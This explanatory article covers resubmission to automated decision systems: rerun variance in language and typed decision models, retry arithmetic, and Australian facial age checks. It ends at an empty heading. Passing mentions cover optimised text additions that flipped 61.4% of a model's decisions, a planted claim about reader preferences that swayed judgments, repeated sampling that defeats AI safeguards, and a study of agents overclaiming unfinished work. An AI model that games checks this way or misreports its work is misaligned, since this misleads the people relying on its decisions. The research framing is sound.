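# Repeated Resubmission to AI Decision Systems: Recourse, Gaming and What Systems Should Reveal

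## Resubmission, scores and decision boundaries

Lenders, employers, schools, websites and health insurers use automated systems to decide who gets a loan or an interview, what grade an essay earns, whether a visitor is old enough, and whether to pay for a treatment. Someone whom such a system refuses can often submit again. *Resubmission* means any further submission by or for the same person about the same matter, changed or unchanged. A rule that works well when everyone tries once may work quite differently when people try many times, because some of those attempts correct the system's mistakes and others exploit them.

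### A loan application that scores 57

Suppose a lender's system scores every application from 0 to 100 and accepts those that score 60 or more. An applicant earns $30,000 a year and owes $8,000. Her application scores 57, so the system rejects it.

The 60 is the *threshold*, the score at or above which the system accepts a case. In a simplified example, the score is 35 plus income minus debts, both in thousands of dollars. (A real system uses many more inputs, and one that reads letters and bank statements follows no formula this simple.) Her score is then 35 + 30 − 8 = 57, and the system accepts anyone whose income exceeds their debts by at least $25,000. On a chart of income against debts, the points where the difference is exactly $25,000 form a straight line. This line is the *decision boundary*, which separates the inputs the system accepts from those it refuses. The threshold is a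 single number that the lender can change in a moment. The applicant would like to know the boundary because it shows how her circumstances would have to change. She could cross it by earning $3,000 more, owing $3,000 less, or some mixture of the two.

Wherever the lender sets the threshold, it will make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* is a loan to someone who will not repay it, and a *false refusal* turns away someone who would have repaid. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 produces fewer false refusals and more false acceptances. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, contrasts criminal trials, which set a high bar to avoid convicting the innocent, with cancer screening, which may accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases. A lender learns of its false acceptances when the borrowers default, but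 it rarely learns of a false refusal, because nobody finds out whether the refused applicant would have repaid. A second application is one of the few ways such a mistake comes to the lender's attention.

The formula above gives the same form a score of 57 every time, so the applicant's *pass probability*, her chance of acceptance on one attempt, is zero. If the score varied by a few points from run to run, her pass probability would be above zero.

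### Six kinds of resubmission

After the refusal she might do any of six things.

| Resubmission | In the example | What the applicant knows | What the system can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical input (a *rerun*) | She sends the same form again | Nothing has changed, and she hopes for a different answer | An exact match, if the lender keeps earlier forms |
| Same facts, reworded | "Shift work plus overtime" becomes "a steady job with regular extra earnings" | Her circumstances are the same, but the new text may read better | Matching figures and new text, whose meaning the lender would have to compare |
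| Error corrected or evidence added | The lender recorded $30,000, and her payslips show $33,000 | The first decision rested on a wrong or incomplete file | A changed figure, usually with a document |
| Circumstances really changed | A raise takes her pay to $33,000 | The first decision is out of date | A changed figure, a later date, perhaps a new payslip |
| False facts | She still earns $30,000 and writes $33,000 | The figure is untrue | A changed figure, and a forged document if she goes that far |
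| Test queries | She sends $31,000, $32,000 and $33,000 in turn, with no wish for the loan | The figures are inventions, and only the answers matter | A run of ordinary-looking forms, visible as a series only if the lender links them |

A form with an income of $33,000 and debts of $8,000 could come from the correction, the raise, the lie or the test, and it scores 60 in all four cases. Improving the scoring formula cannot distinguish them, because the formula receives the same numbers each time. Telling the honest forms from the others requires information beyond these two numbers, such as a payslip, a call to the employer, the date or a record of earlier attempts.

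A long gap between two applications may be only weak evidence that anything has changed in between. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) simulates refused candidates who get advice and come back later. In its model, the chance of reapplying depends on how far a candidate has followed the advice and how long ago they last applied. The chance is (1 − *u*) · *p* + *u*, where *p* is a base probability that falls as the candidate's distance from the goal score grows, and *u* is the share of a fixed waiting period that has passed. A candidate who has done little, with *p* at 0.2, reapplies with probability 0.6 halfway through the period and with certainty at its end. The weakness of the gap as evidence depends on these modelling assumptions being roughly right. They are reasonable, but they are not measurements of real applicants.

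A lender cannot recognise a resubmission unless it knows that both forms came from the same person. In its proposal for controlling AI-assisted submissions, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats identity checks and limits on attempts as inseparable because, without identity checks, people get round a limit by opening more accounts. Patent offices and courts check who is applying but do not limit filings, and most peer-review systems neither check identity nor limit submissions effectively.

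Rewording is the hardest of the six to classify. It has little effect on a system that uses only figures, but it may have a large effect on one that processes text. Small changes in wording can also gradually turn a true statement into a false one, as can happen when someone tailors a CV to a job advertisement.

### Generative models and typed decision models

Many scoring systems are still conventional formulas or statistical models that use a fixed list of fields. Two newer types of AI model can process the whole application, including letters.

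One is the generative model, the technology behind chatbots, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To use it for decisions, the lender puts the application and the lending policy into a prompt and asks for an answer in a fixed format. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives a small example in which the model is given a customer's complaint about a double charge and must output which team should deal with it, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund. If the format includes a score, the model generates "57" the same way it generates any other text. Instead of having the model write an answer, software can also read the probabilities that the model gives to "accept" and "refuse" as its next token.

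A *typed decision model* returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and produces no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines the class by its interface. The caller supplies a *state*, meaning the text or data about the case, and one or more questions, each with a finite list of permitted answers. For each question, the model returns probabilities for the permitted answers only. It treats the questions separately but handles them in one pass. The caller's software is meant to act on the probabilities, for instance by comparing them with a threshold. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), the state is a note about a 58-year-old man with chest pressure and very low blood pressure. The question is how urgently he needs care, with three possible answers ranging from immediate to non-urgent.

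The commercial class began in mid-September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released a model called Jev. Its founder, Almeida (2026), described it in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* as a function call: "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". Jev accepts three types of question, which TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists as Choice (pick an option from a list), Score (rate the case on a rubric) and Noul (estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a statement is true). The company advises customers to ask narrow questions and combine the answers in their own code. A lender following that advice would ask separately how steady the applicant's income is, how heavy her debts are and how good her documents are. It would then use its own formula to turn the answers into a score out of 100 and compare that score with a threshold of 60. The formula's weights and the threshold would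 be in the lender's software, outside the model.

Competitors to Jev appeared within weeks. In October, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reported that Microsoft had made Microsoft-Decision-1 by further training an open model with nine billion parameters, and was offering it at Jev's price. OpenAI's version became generally available on 22 October, according to *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026). Perplexity, Liquid AI and Cloudflare have similar models.

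Tang and Zheng read 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release and traced nearly all its components to earlier work. They found clear gains in speed and cost, but no sign that the typed format by itself made answers more accurate than reading label probabilities from an ordinary language model. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) cites work in which Jev's yes/no probabilities ranked cases well, but 0.5 was a poor cutoff between yes and no. A lender that accepted applicants at 0.5 without checking could therefore rank them sensibly but set its cutoff too high or too low.

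The lack of text is a disadvantage for the person receiving the decision. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), which tested Jev on whether patients' records met the conditions for joining a trial, notes that the model returned a label, probabilities and a confidence score but no rationale. A generative model can write out a reason for refusing, although Delaunay cites earlier audits in which such reasons often sounded plausible but did not match the computation behind the answer.

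### Cheap attempts and informative answers

A loan officer who reads the same file twice is likely to notice, and the applicant may wait days for the second answer. An automated system can reply at once, and it has no memory of the first file unless the lender gives it one. Almeida puts Jev's response time at 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for leading generative models. Much of that difference comes from not generating text. Delaunay compared a decision model with a generative model built on the same base. The decision model took about 130 milliseconds. The generative model took about as long to produce a single token, roughly one second to write a structured answer, and 18 seconds or more when it reasoned step by step first.

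The price has dropped as well. Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens of input, and Willison (2026), in *Release*, gives ten cents for OpenAI's equivalent, with no charge for output in either case. The cost of each decision used to discourage endless retries, but at Jev's price a lender could score a 2,000-token application a thousand times for about eight cents, so cost gives it almost no reason to limit them. Applicants can use generative models to draft the letters and software agents to fill in and send the forms. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv responded to the volume of AI-assisted submissions by limiting each submitter to two a month.

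The answers also carry more than they used to. A bare refusal has one of two possible values. Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, by Tang and Zheng's account, which makes a hundred. This output goes to the lender's software, and the applicant sees only as much of it as the lender passes on. But a lender that shows her "57, minimum 60" has told her how far she fell short, and less obvious disclosures can give away just as much. Decision models often return a "confidence" beside the probabilities, and the clinical-trial study gives the documented formula for Jev's:

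$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

where *p*<sub>max</sub> is the highest of the probabilities and *K* is the number of permitted answers. With two answers, accept and refuse, a refusal at probability 0.6 has a confidence of (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. Anyone who knows the formula can run it backwards and get 0.6 from 0.2. A lender that conceals the probability and displays the confidence has therefore concealed nothing. (The definition can vary with the software. Delaunay found that a popular program for running such models locally had changed its formula between versions, so that the same three probabilities gave a confidence of 0.63 under the old one and 0.84 under the new.)

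### Another chance and more knowledge

Resubmitting may give the applicant another chance of acceptance and, separately, may teach her something about the decision rule.

Another chance exists only where the system's answer can vary. Write σ<sub>k</sub> for the pass probability on attempt *k*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that every one of them fails is the product of the terms (1 − σ<sub>k</sub>), and the chance of at least one acceptance is

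$$1 - \prod_k (1 - \sigma_k)$$

The formula appears in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026), which applies it to a registry that examines add-on skills for AI agents before admitting them. A skill's author can resubmit a useless skill until it gets through. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, the chance of passing at least once in two attempts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If the chance is zero, it stays zero after a thousand attempts. Some deployed systems are deterministic, meaning they always give the same input the same result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) calculates how 1,000 job applicants would have fared under 495 hiring models from one vendor, pymetrics, which was possible because those models are deterministic. A rejected candidate gains nothing from a rerun of the same model, though a different employer's model might accept them. Hosted Jev varies a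 little. In one test that Tang and Zheng cite, 4 of 510 labels changed on an identical repeat.

An applicant can learn about a decision rule by resubmitting even if its scores don't vary randomly, and random variation makes the rule harder to learn. Under the fixed formula in the example, an applicant who is refused at $30,000 and accepted at $34,000 knows that the boundary for someone with her debts lies between the two. With enough resubmissions, she could reconstruct the rule from its answers, which is called model extraction. If the score varied randomly, she could conclude much less from the same two answers. A lottery is the opposite extreme, because each ticket gives a player another chance to win, but no number of losing tickets helps the player predict the next draw.

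In practice the effects often occur together, because what an applicant learns from one attempt can raise the probability of passing the next. Tang and Zheng report an experiment on Jev that gives some idea of how large this effect can be. The experimenter took cases that Jev had decided correctly and added text that did not change the right answer. A neutral addition changed 2.2% of the decisions, a single addition aimed at a particular wrong answer changed 16.9%, and optimised additions changed 61.4%. Searching for the right words changed far more decisions than random rewording would have.

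A measure against one effect can leave the other unchanged. If the lender keeps its first decision as a *stored answer* and returns it whenever the same form is submitted, a rerun no longer gives the applicant another chance, but she can still make small changes to the form and see how the result changes. If the lender hides its scores instead, she learns less from each attempt, but a rerun is as likely to succeed as before.

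## How often the same case gets a different answer

If the lender in the example replaced its formula with an AI model, the same form might score 57 on one run and 61 on the next. *Rerun variance* is how much a system's answers differ across reruns. In laboratory tests, it ranges from zero to a fifth of all outcomes.

### Why an unchanged form can get a new answer

A generative model computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.55 and "refuse" 0.45, a lender using it would refuse the same form about 45 times in 100. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Companies using a model cannot always choose that setting. *Fast, Cheap, and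 Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models it tested accept only the default temperature when they reason before answering, and that the interface has no way to fix the random numbers. A typed decision model returns the probabilities, so it does not need sampling.

Answers can change even at temperature 0, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A machine that keeps four significant digits rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and its routines split up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the last digits of the model's probabilities. This usually doesn't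 affect the answer, but it can when "accept" and "refuse" are almost tied.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) says that nearly all hosted models vary mainly because the load on the server, and therefore the batch size, changes unpredictably. The answer an applicant gets can thus depend on how many other people are using the same server at that moment.

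The model itself may also change between two attempts. Customers can often request a model by a general name, which points to whatever version the provider currently offers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, requested the latest version of Jev and, in their main runs, did not record which version answered. They also reached another model through a broker that spread their requests over 11 providers. Such changes are hard to detect because outcomes also vary between runs of the same version. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, repeated a May test in August under the same general name, and about 19% of outcomes changed. But about as many changed between runs on a single day in October, when she had fixed the version.

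Ties can change the answer even when the model gives a CV the same score each time. Suppose an employer shortlists the five highest-scoring CVs, and the fifth and sixth have equal scores. If the employer breaks the tie by a random draw or by order of arrival, the same CV can make the list once and miss it the next time. Coarse scores make ties more common. In the test by Ul Haq and colleagues, the generative models had to choose a whole level on each criterion, such as 3 out of 4, while the typed models' probabilities allowed scores in between.

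### What deterministic inference removes

Engineers can make *inference*, the running of a trained model, deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab did this with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, then gave identical outputs. Inference was slower, however. In one test from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the time for a job rose from 26 seconds to 42.

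On a shared server, deterministic inference slows other customers' requests too. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output forced its whole batch through the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. This may be why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification. *LLM-42* proposes generating all text at normal speed, then checking it only for requests that need deterministic output and redoing any parts that fail. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant shape, because most ordinary routines then give a token the same result wherever it sits in the batch.

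Besides batch size, a server may vary the size of the pieces in which it processes a long input, and it may reuse earlier calculations kept in memory. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, varied all of these in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, with their deterministic modes switched on. They checked whether the raw numbers used to choose the next token matched to the last bit. On the open model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category, and one program matched in none of 90 comparisons when the input was processed in different-sized pieces. A mismatch in the last bit rarely changes a decision, so these figures are weak evidence of how many answers would differ. The researchers' own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven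 models.

Vosti's guarantee applies to a fixed model, a fixed configuration, the same prompt and the same starting point for the random numbers. With that starting point fixed, even sampled text repeats exactly. The guarantee ends when the provider updates the model or moves it to different hardware, and *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be deterministic and still produce different outputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover random tie-breaking or rewording, and it doesn't ensure that a repeated answer is correct.

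### Seven runs over 572 CVs

The November 2026 study by Ul Haq and colleagues shows how much rerun variance can matter in hiring. The researchers scored 572 English-language CVs, each against the job description for its field. There were 11 job descriptions, one per occupation, with between 41 and 65 CVs for each. Four models answered the same questions about each CV, on topics such as skills, experience and seniority. A fixed formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counted as a fit. The researchers ran the whole process seven times with the same inputs.

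They measured two kinds of instability. A *label flip* is a run in which a CV's label, fit or not fit, differs from its most common label. For *shortlist disagreement*, they averaged each CV's seven scores, took the top five CVs for each job, and counted how many of these were missing from a single run's top five.

| Model | Type | Typical spread of a CV's score (standard deviation) | Label flips | Shortlist disagreement |
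|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 4.11 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Generative | 1.43 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| Jev | Typed | 0.50 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | Typed | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-6 Luna, about one and a half of the five names on a typical shortlist would change from run to run, while with Jev, one name would change in about one of every seven shortlists. Shortlists are less stable than labels partly because of ties and partly because a candidate's place depends on everyone else's score as well as their own.

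Laya was perfectly consistent but not useful. On a second set of CVs with known labels, it had a 52% chance of ranking a suitable CV above an unsuitable one, barely better than guessing. The figure was 63% for Jev and 65% for GPT-6 Luna, so none of the models was especially good at the task.

Rerun variance can also hide demographic bias. The researchers added one line to the top of each CV, giving a gender, an ethnicity, a region of origin or just a name, and scored it again. With Jev, up to 8.2% of shortlisted candidates dropped off the shortlist after the line was added, compared with 2.9% when the CVs were rerun unchanged. Because Jev's scores varied so little between identical runs, the researchers could detect small effects. For example, CVs with typically Black names scored 0.24 points higher than those with white names, and CVs with Asian names scored 0.11 points lower.

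With GPT-6 Luna, the added line removed between 24.5% and 50% of the shortlist, but a rerun without the line removed 29.6%. None of the line's effects on the model's scores or ranks was statistically significant. The model's estimated biases were about as large as Jev's, but its scores varied eight times as much, so a real bias of that size could easily have gone undetected. An auditor who ran GPT-6 Luna only once with each version could also blame a name for a change that a rerun would have produced anyway.

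### Stable averages and unstable decisions

Yorke's study shows how a system can look steady overall while many of its individual decisions change. She used GPT-4.1 as an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades other texts. For each of 500 prompts, it compared fixed answers from two models and gave one of them a win, a tie or a loss. She ran the same setup three times at temperature 0. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the outcomes differed between two runs. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled out in the overall score.

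The 21.2% is probably higher than most systems would show. Yorke deliberately chose two models of nearly equal strength, which made close calls common, and each outcome combined two judgments made with the answers in opposite orders. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. When she asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed on a rerun. She also cites a study that reran four judges ten times and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed.

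Changes can also cancel out when fewer decisions change. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected 350 of Jev's decisions in two rounds. Seven decisions changed, but the number of correct ones changed by only one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 records of unfinished work by AI agents, eight times each, to see whether the agent had admitted that the work was incomplete. The verdicts conflicted for 69 records (8.9%), but the study's main rates moved by less than one percentage point.

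A lender that monitors only its acceptance rate would miss this kind of instability, because wrongly refusing one applicant and wrongly accepting another cancel out in the rate.

Consistency on the parts of a decision does not guarantee consistency on the whole. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges grade 52 research papers by AI agents four times each, against long lists of conditions set by scientists. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on single conditions, giving the same rating all four times on about 93% to 95% of them, against 88% to 90% for GPT-6 Astra. But its overall grade was the same all four times for only 30 of the 52 papers (57.7%), compared with 45 (86.5%) for GPT-6 Astra.

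This is because a paper had to meet every condition to pass, and GPT-6 Astra's inconsistent ratings tended to fall on papers that had already failed for other reasons, so they did not change the result. The same applies to a loan application if the lender sets several requirements. A varying rating on one requirement changes the applicant's result if the application meets all the others, but not if it clearly fails another.

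### The same facts in different words

Rewording a case usually changes more decisions than rerunning it. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested this with American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models, told to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles to suit writers of different ages, places, education levels and social positions. Three AI systems then decided whether the complainant should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money.

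Across 1,000 complaints, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% with Jev. GPT-4o-mini awarded money for only 8.6% of the versions. If it had chosen those versions at random, two versions of a complaint would have got different decisions about 16% of the time, roughly four times the actual rate. GPT-4o-mini awarded money for some of the 36 styles but not others in 14.6% of complaints, and GPT-5-mini did so in 22.9%.

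Again, little of this showed up in the averages. Cases written in the style of older, better-educated or wealthier people did slightly better, but the rate of monetary awards never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. All three systems also responded far more strongly to changes in the facts than in style.

Paraphrasing a case moved Jev's probabilities over four times as much as rerunning it. When Priest submitted identical text twice, Jev's preferred remedy changed 2.5% of the time, and its probabilities moved by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 (identical sets of probabilities) to 1 (sets with nothing in common). Listing the possible remedies in reverse order moved them by 0.058, and a paraphrase in the same style moved them by 0.091.

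Some of the rewrites altered the facts. Two other AI models checked a sample, and one flagged a material change in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%. When Priest removed the suspect rewrites, the rate of disagreement over money fell only slightly, to 94% of its earlier level for GPT-4o-mini and 92% for Jev. Rewriting every complaint in one neutral style narrowed some of the gaps between groups but made individual decisions no more stable, perhaps because the neutral version is just another paraphrase.

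A model that almost always repeats its answer can still be easy to sway. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) asked three typed models to choose the better of two texts, and sent each request five times. Jev and Cloudflare's Clef Flash changed their choice on 1.7% to 3.2% of repeats, and Perplexity's Decider on at most 0.08%. The researchers then added a note saying that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one text, and changed which text the note favored. Although the models were instructed to judge only the texts, this change altered the Decider's choice of the funnier text in 40.4% of pairs. Someone who wanted a different answer from the Decider would therefore gain almost nothing by resubmitting the same request, but might gain a lot by adding a claim that other readers preferred their text.

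### Why the changes cluster near the boundary

A small movement in a score changes the decision only if the score was already close to the threshold. Rao and Callison-Burch saw this when Jev graded students' chemistry answers. They ran 819 judgments five times, each on whether an answer met a particular criterion. Only 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once when the question was yes or no, and 3.3% when Jev chose from a list of labels. Whenever a verdict changed, the case's average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff. The probabilities moved much more often than the verdicts. Even in the format where they were steadiest, only 35.8% of cases got identical probabilities all five times, but most of the movement was too small, or too far from 0.5, to change a verdict.

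Generative models show a similar but less regular pattern. In Yorke's study, a rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties and about 5% of those with the widest margins. Ul Haq and colleagues recalculated their label flips for every pass mark from 5 to 95 and found the most flips where many CVs scored close to the mark.

Decisions near the boundary are also the least accurate. On a larger set of the chemistry answers, Jev was wrong in 46.1% of the cases closest to 0.5, and in fewer than 10% of those closest to 0 or 1. A refusal near the boundary, or an acceptance that follows on a second try, is therefore weak evidence of what the correct decision was.

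These percentages do not measure how often a real lender or employer would change its answer. The studies tested models in the laboratory, mostly within a few days, and several used tasks quite unlike a loan application. A deployed system may add fixed rules and human reviewers, or return a stored answer, any of which could reduce its rerun variance. Some deployed systems, such as the pymetrics hiring models, have no rerun variance. The rate also depends on how many applicants fall near the threshold, which varies by lender.

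The effect of distance from the threshold is easier to generalize. Suppose an applicant needs 60 and her scores follow a bell curve around an average of 57. If they varied as much as GPT-6 Luna's CV scores, she would pass about 23% of the time. With GPT-6.1 Sol's spread she would pass about 2% of the time, and with Jev's almost never. An applicant who averages 40 would have almost no chance with any of these models. Variation also hurts people who should pass. With GPT-6 Luna's spread, an applicant who averages 62 would fail about 31% of the time, and a rerun would give her a good chance of reversing an unlucky refusal.

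## Retrying until the answer is yes

If an applicant's result varies from run to run, she can keep submitting the same form until it is accepted. Even if each run is unlikely to accept her, her chance of being accepted at least once grows with every submission, whether or not she is qualified.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an applicant's pass probability is *p* on every attempt and the attempts are independent, her chance of *k* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one acceptance then becomes

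$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For the applicant who averages 57, with scores that vary as much as GPT-6 Luna's, three attempts would raise the chance of passing from 23% to about 55%, and ten would raise it to 93%. With GPT-6.1 Sol's smaller spread, ten attempts would give her only about a 17% chance. (By the same arithmetic, repeated sampling raises the chance that an AI model's safeguards fail at least once.)

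The lender cares more about the effect on everyone it accepts. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them are qualified, meaning they would repay the loan. On each attempt, the system accepts a qualified applicant with probability 0.80 and an unqualified one with probability 0.05. Applicants who are refused try again until they are accepted or run out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Qualified applicants accepted (of 200) | Unqualified applicants accepted (of 800) | Qualified share of those accepted |
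|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 192 | 78 | 71% |
| 3 | 198 | 114 | 63% |
| 5 | 200 | 181 | 52% |
| 10 | 200 | 321 | 38% |

The share falls because few qualified applicants remain after the early attempts. After the first attempt, the refused group contains 40 qualified applicants and 760 unqualified ones. The system accepts 32 of the 40 and 38 of the 760 on the second attempt, then about 6 more qualified applicants and 36 more unqualified ones on the third. Someone accepted on the third attempt therefore has about a 15% chance of being qualified, compared with 20% for an applicant picked at random.

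A second attempt may still be worth allowing. It cuts false refusals from 40 to 8 and adds 38 false acceptances, so it does more good than harm if a false refusal is at least 1.2 times as bad as a false acceptance. For a third attempt to do more good than harm, a false refusal would have to be at least about 5.6 times as bad.

The table also assumes that everyone is equally persistent. If the qualified applicants went to another lender after one refusal while the unqualified ones tried ten times, only a third of those accepted would be qualified.

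The problem is that one acceptance overrides any number of refusals. If the lender ran every form three times itself and followed the majority, it would accept about 90% of the qualified applicants and 0.7% of the unqualified ones. About 97% of the people it accepted would be qualified, compared with 63% when applicants can stop at the first yes.

### Errors that repeat

Now suppose the lender's system makes the same error each time a person applies. Its formula always refuses the same 40 qualified applicants, perhaps because it leaves out overtime pay, and always accepts the same 40 unqualified ones. The results of the first attempt are the same as before, but after ten attempts the qualified share is still 80% and the 40 people wrongly refused are still refused. A lender that looks only at first attempts cannot tell this system from the one in the table, but it could by rerunning a sample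 of forms.

Many systems probably fall between these two cases, because their answers change mostly for applicants near the boundary. Suppose 80 of the unqualified applicants are near the boundary and have a 50% chance of passing on each attempt, while the other 720 have no chance. About 40 of them again pass on the first attempt, but only about 80 pass within ten attempts, and the qualified share falls to 71% instead of 38%. In general, when people's pass probabilities differ, putting the average into the formula overstates how many will eventually pass.

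### Facial age estimation in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. One popular check is facial age estimation, in which software estimates a person's age from an image of their face.

In March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reviewed the first three months of the country's under-16 social media ban. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until it gave a result of 16 or over. Some allowed ten or more attempts, although the recommended maximum was five. Wilson's *Jury out on child ban compliance by social media giants* reports that in May the head of eSafety, Julie Inman Grant, told a Senate hearing that one platform had allowed an average of 24 face-scan attempts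 a day but had since reversed the practice. Rintoul's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban* instead describes 24 as the number of retries the app allowed in a day, and adds that Inman Grant would not name the app for legal reasons.

How much the extra attempts help depends on the child's age. The regulator notes that facial age estimation makes more errors for children near 16. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, an Australian government trial found a "grey zone" of about two to three years on either side of an age limit. Outside a reasonable buffer, the chance of a wrong decision fell towards zero. Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline* reports a mean error of 1.1 years for people aged 13 to 17 in one vendor's internal testing.

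That figure allows a rough estimate of the chance of passing. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age, a child who has just turned 15 would get a result of 16 or over about 23% of the time, and one who has just turned 14 about 7% of the time. With five independent attempts, their chances of passing at least once would be 74% and 32%. With 24 such attempts, the 15-year-old would be almost certain to pass, and the 14-year-old would have an 84% chance.

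The real chances are probably lower, because part of the error is the same in every scan. A child with a young-looking face will look young in most pictures, and may fail all 24 times. A child who looks older may pass every time. The regulator gives the example of Jo, a 15-year-old who passes a face scan and keeps an account. A few weeks later, Jo's father reports the account. The platform asks for another age check and lets Jo choose the method, so Jo picks the face scan again and passes. The platform learns very little from the second scan, because whatever made the software overestimate Jo's age the first time is likely to do so again.

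At least one platform also invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered their age wrongly. Most people in such a group are presumably under 16, so many of those who pass will be too, even if the check is fairly accurate. Other children did not need a face scan, because some platforms blocked them for only a few hours after they entered an under-16 date of birth and then let them try again with an earlier date.

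The regulator thinks it likely that many children kept their accounts by repeating age checks, but gives no number. Retries were probably not the main reason children kept accounts. In the regulator's survey of 898 parents in January and February 2026, 66.8% of those whose child still had an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. According to data eSafety published in July, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% before the law to 42.1% three months after it took effect.

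The regulator wants a sequence of different checks that together give more confidence than any one of them. It accepts that people need another attempt after a genuine technical problem. But if a platform has reason to suspect that a user who passed one check is under 16, it should require a second, more robust check, such as one based on a bank account or an identity document. Some platforms have since set reasonable limits on attempts.

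Enforcement has been slow. In March, eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To win a case, the regulator must prove that a platform lacked appropriate systems and processes, not just that children have accounts. The regulator had taken no enforcement action under the ban by the May hearing. In June, the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand documents from age-check providers as well as platforms (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (McConvey, 2026) reported the expansion of powers in September.

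On 20 October, the communications minister said that Inman Grant was using the new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over the five services, but the regulator had not yet filed one (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). The High Court began hearing two constitutional challenges to the law on 3 November (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

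### What a wrongly refused 17-year-old could do

Under the same rough assumptions, someone who has just turned 17 would fail a face scan about 23% of the time. If the errors were independent, nearly everyone in this group would pass within five attempts. But a 17-year-old who looks 14 may fail every time, so retries help least when the scan keeps making the same error.

A different kind of evidence would help more than another face scan, because a 17-year-old can truthfully show that they are over 16, while a 15-year-old would have to forge a document or borrow someone else's. A sensible system would therefore allow a few repeat scans, in case an image is blurred or an upload fails, and then offer another method.

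The Australian rules are broadly consistent with this. eSafety's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* calls for accessible and timely review. It also explains that platforms may offer government ID as a way to prove age only if they also provide a reasonable alternative. The law firm Clayton Utz reads the guidance as calling for a way to reinstate accounts that a platform has wrongly restricted. A 17-year-old who has no suitable bank account and doesn't want to share an identity document should therefore still have a way to regain access, though it may be slower.

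By March, the regulator had received some complaints about platforms blocking people aged 16 or over, but it did not think the problem was widespread. The problem could become more common as platforms tighten their limits on retries, because some 16- and 17-year-olds have presumably been relying on repeated attempts too.

### Reporting the highest score or all scores

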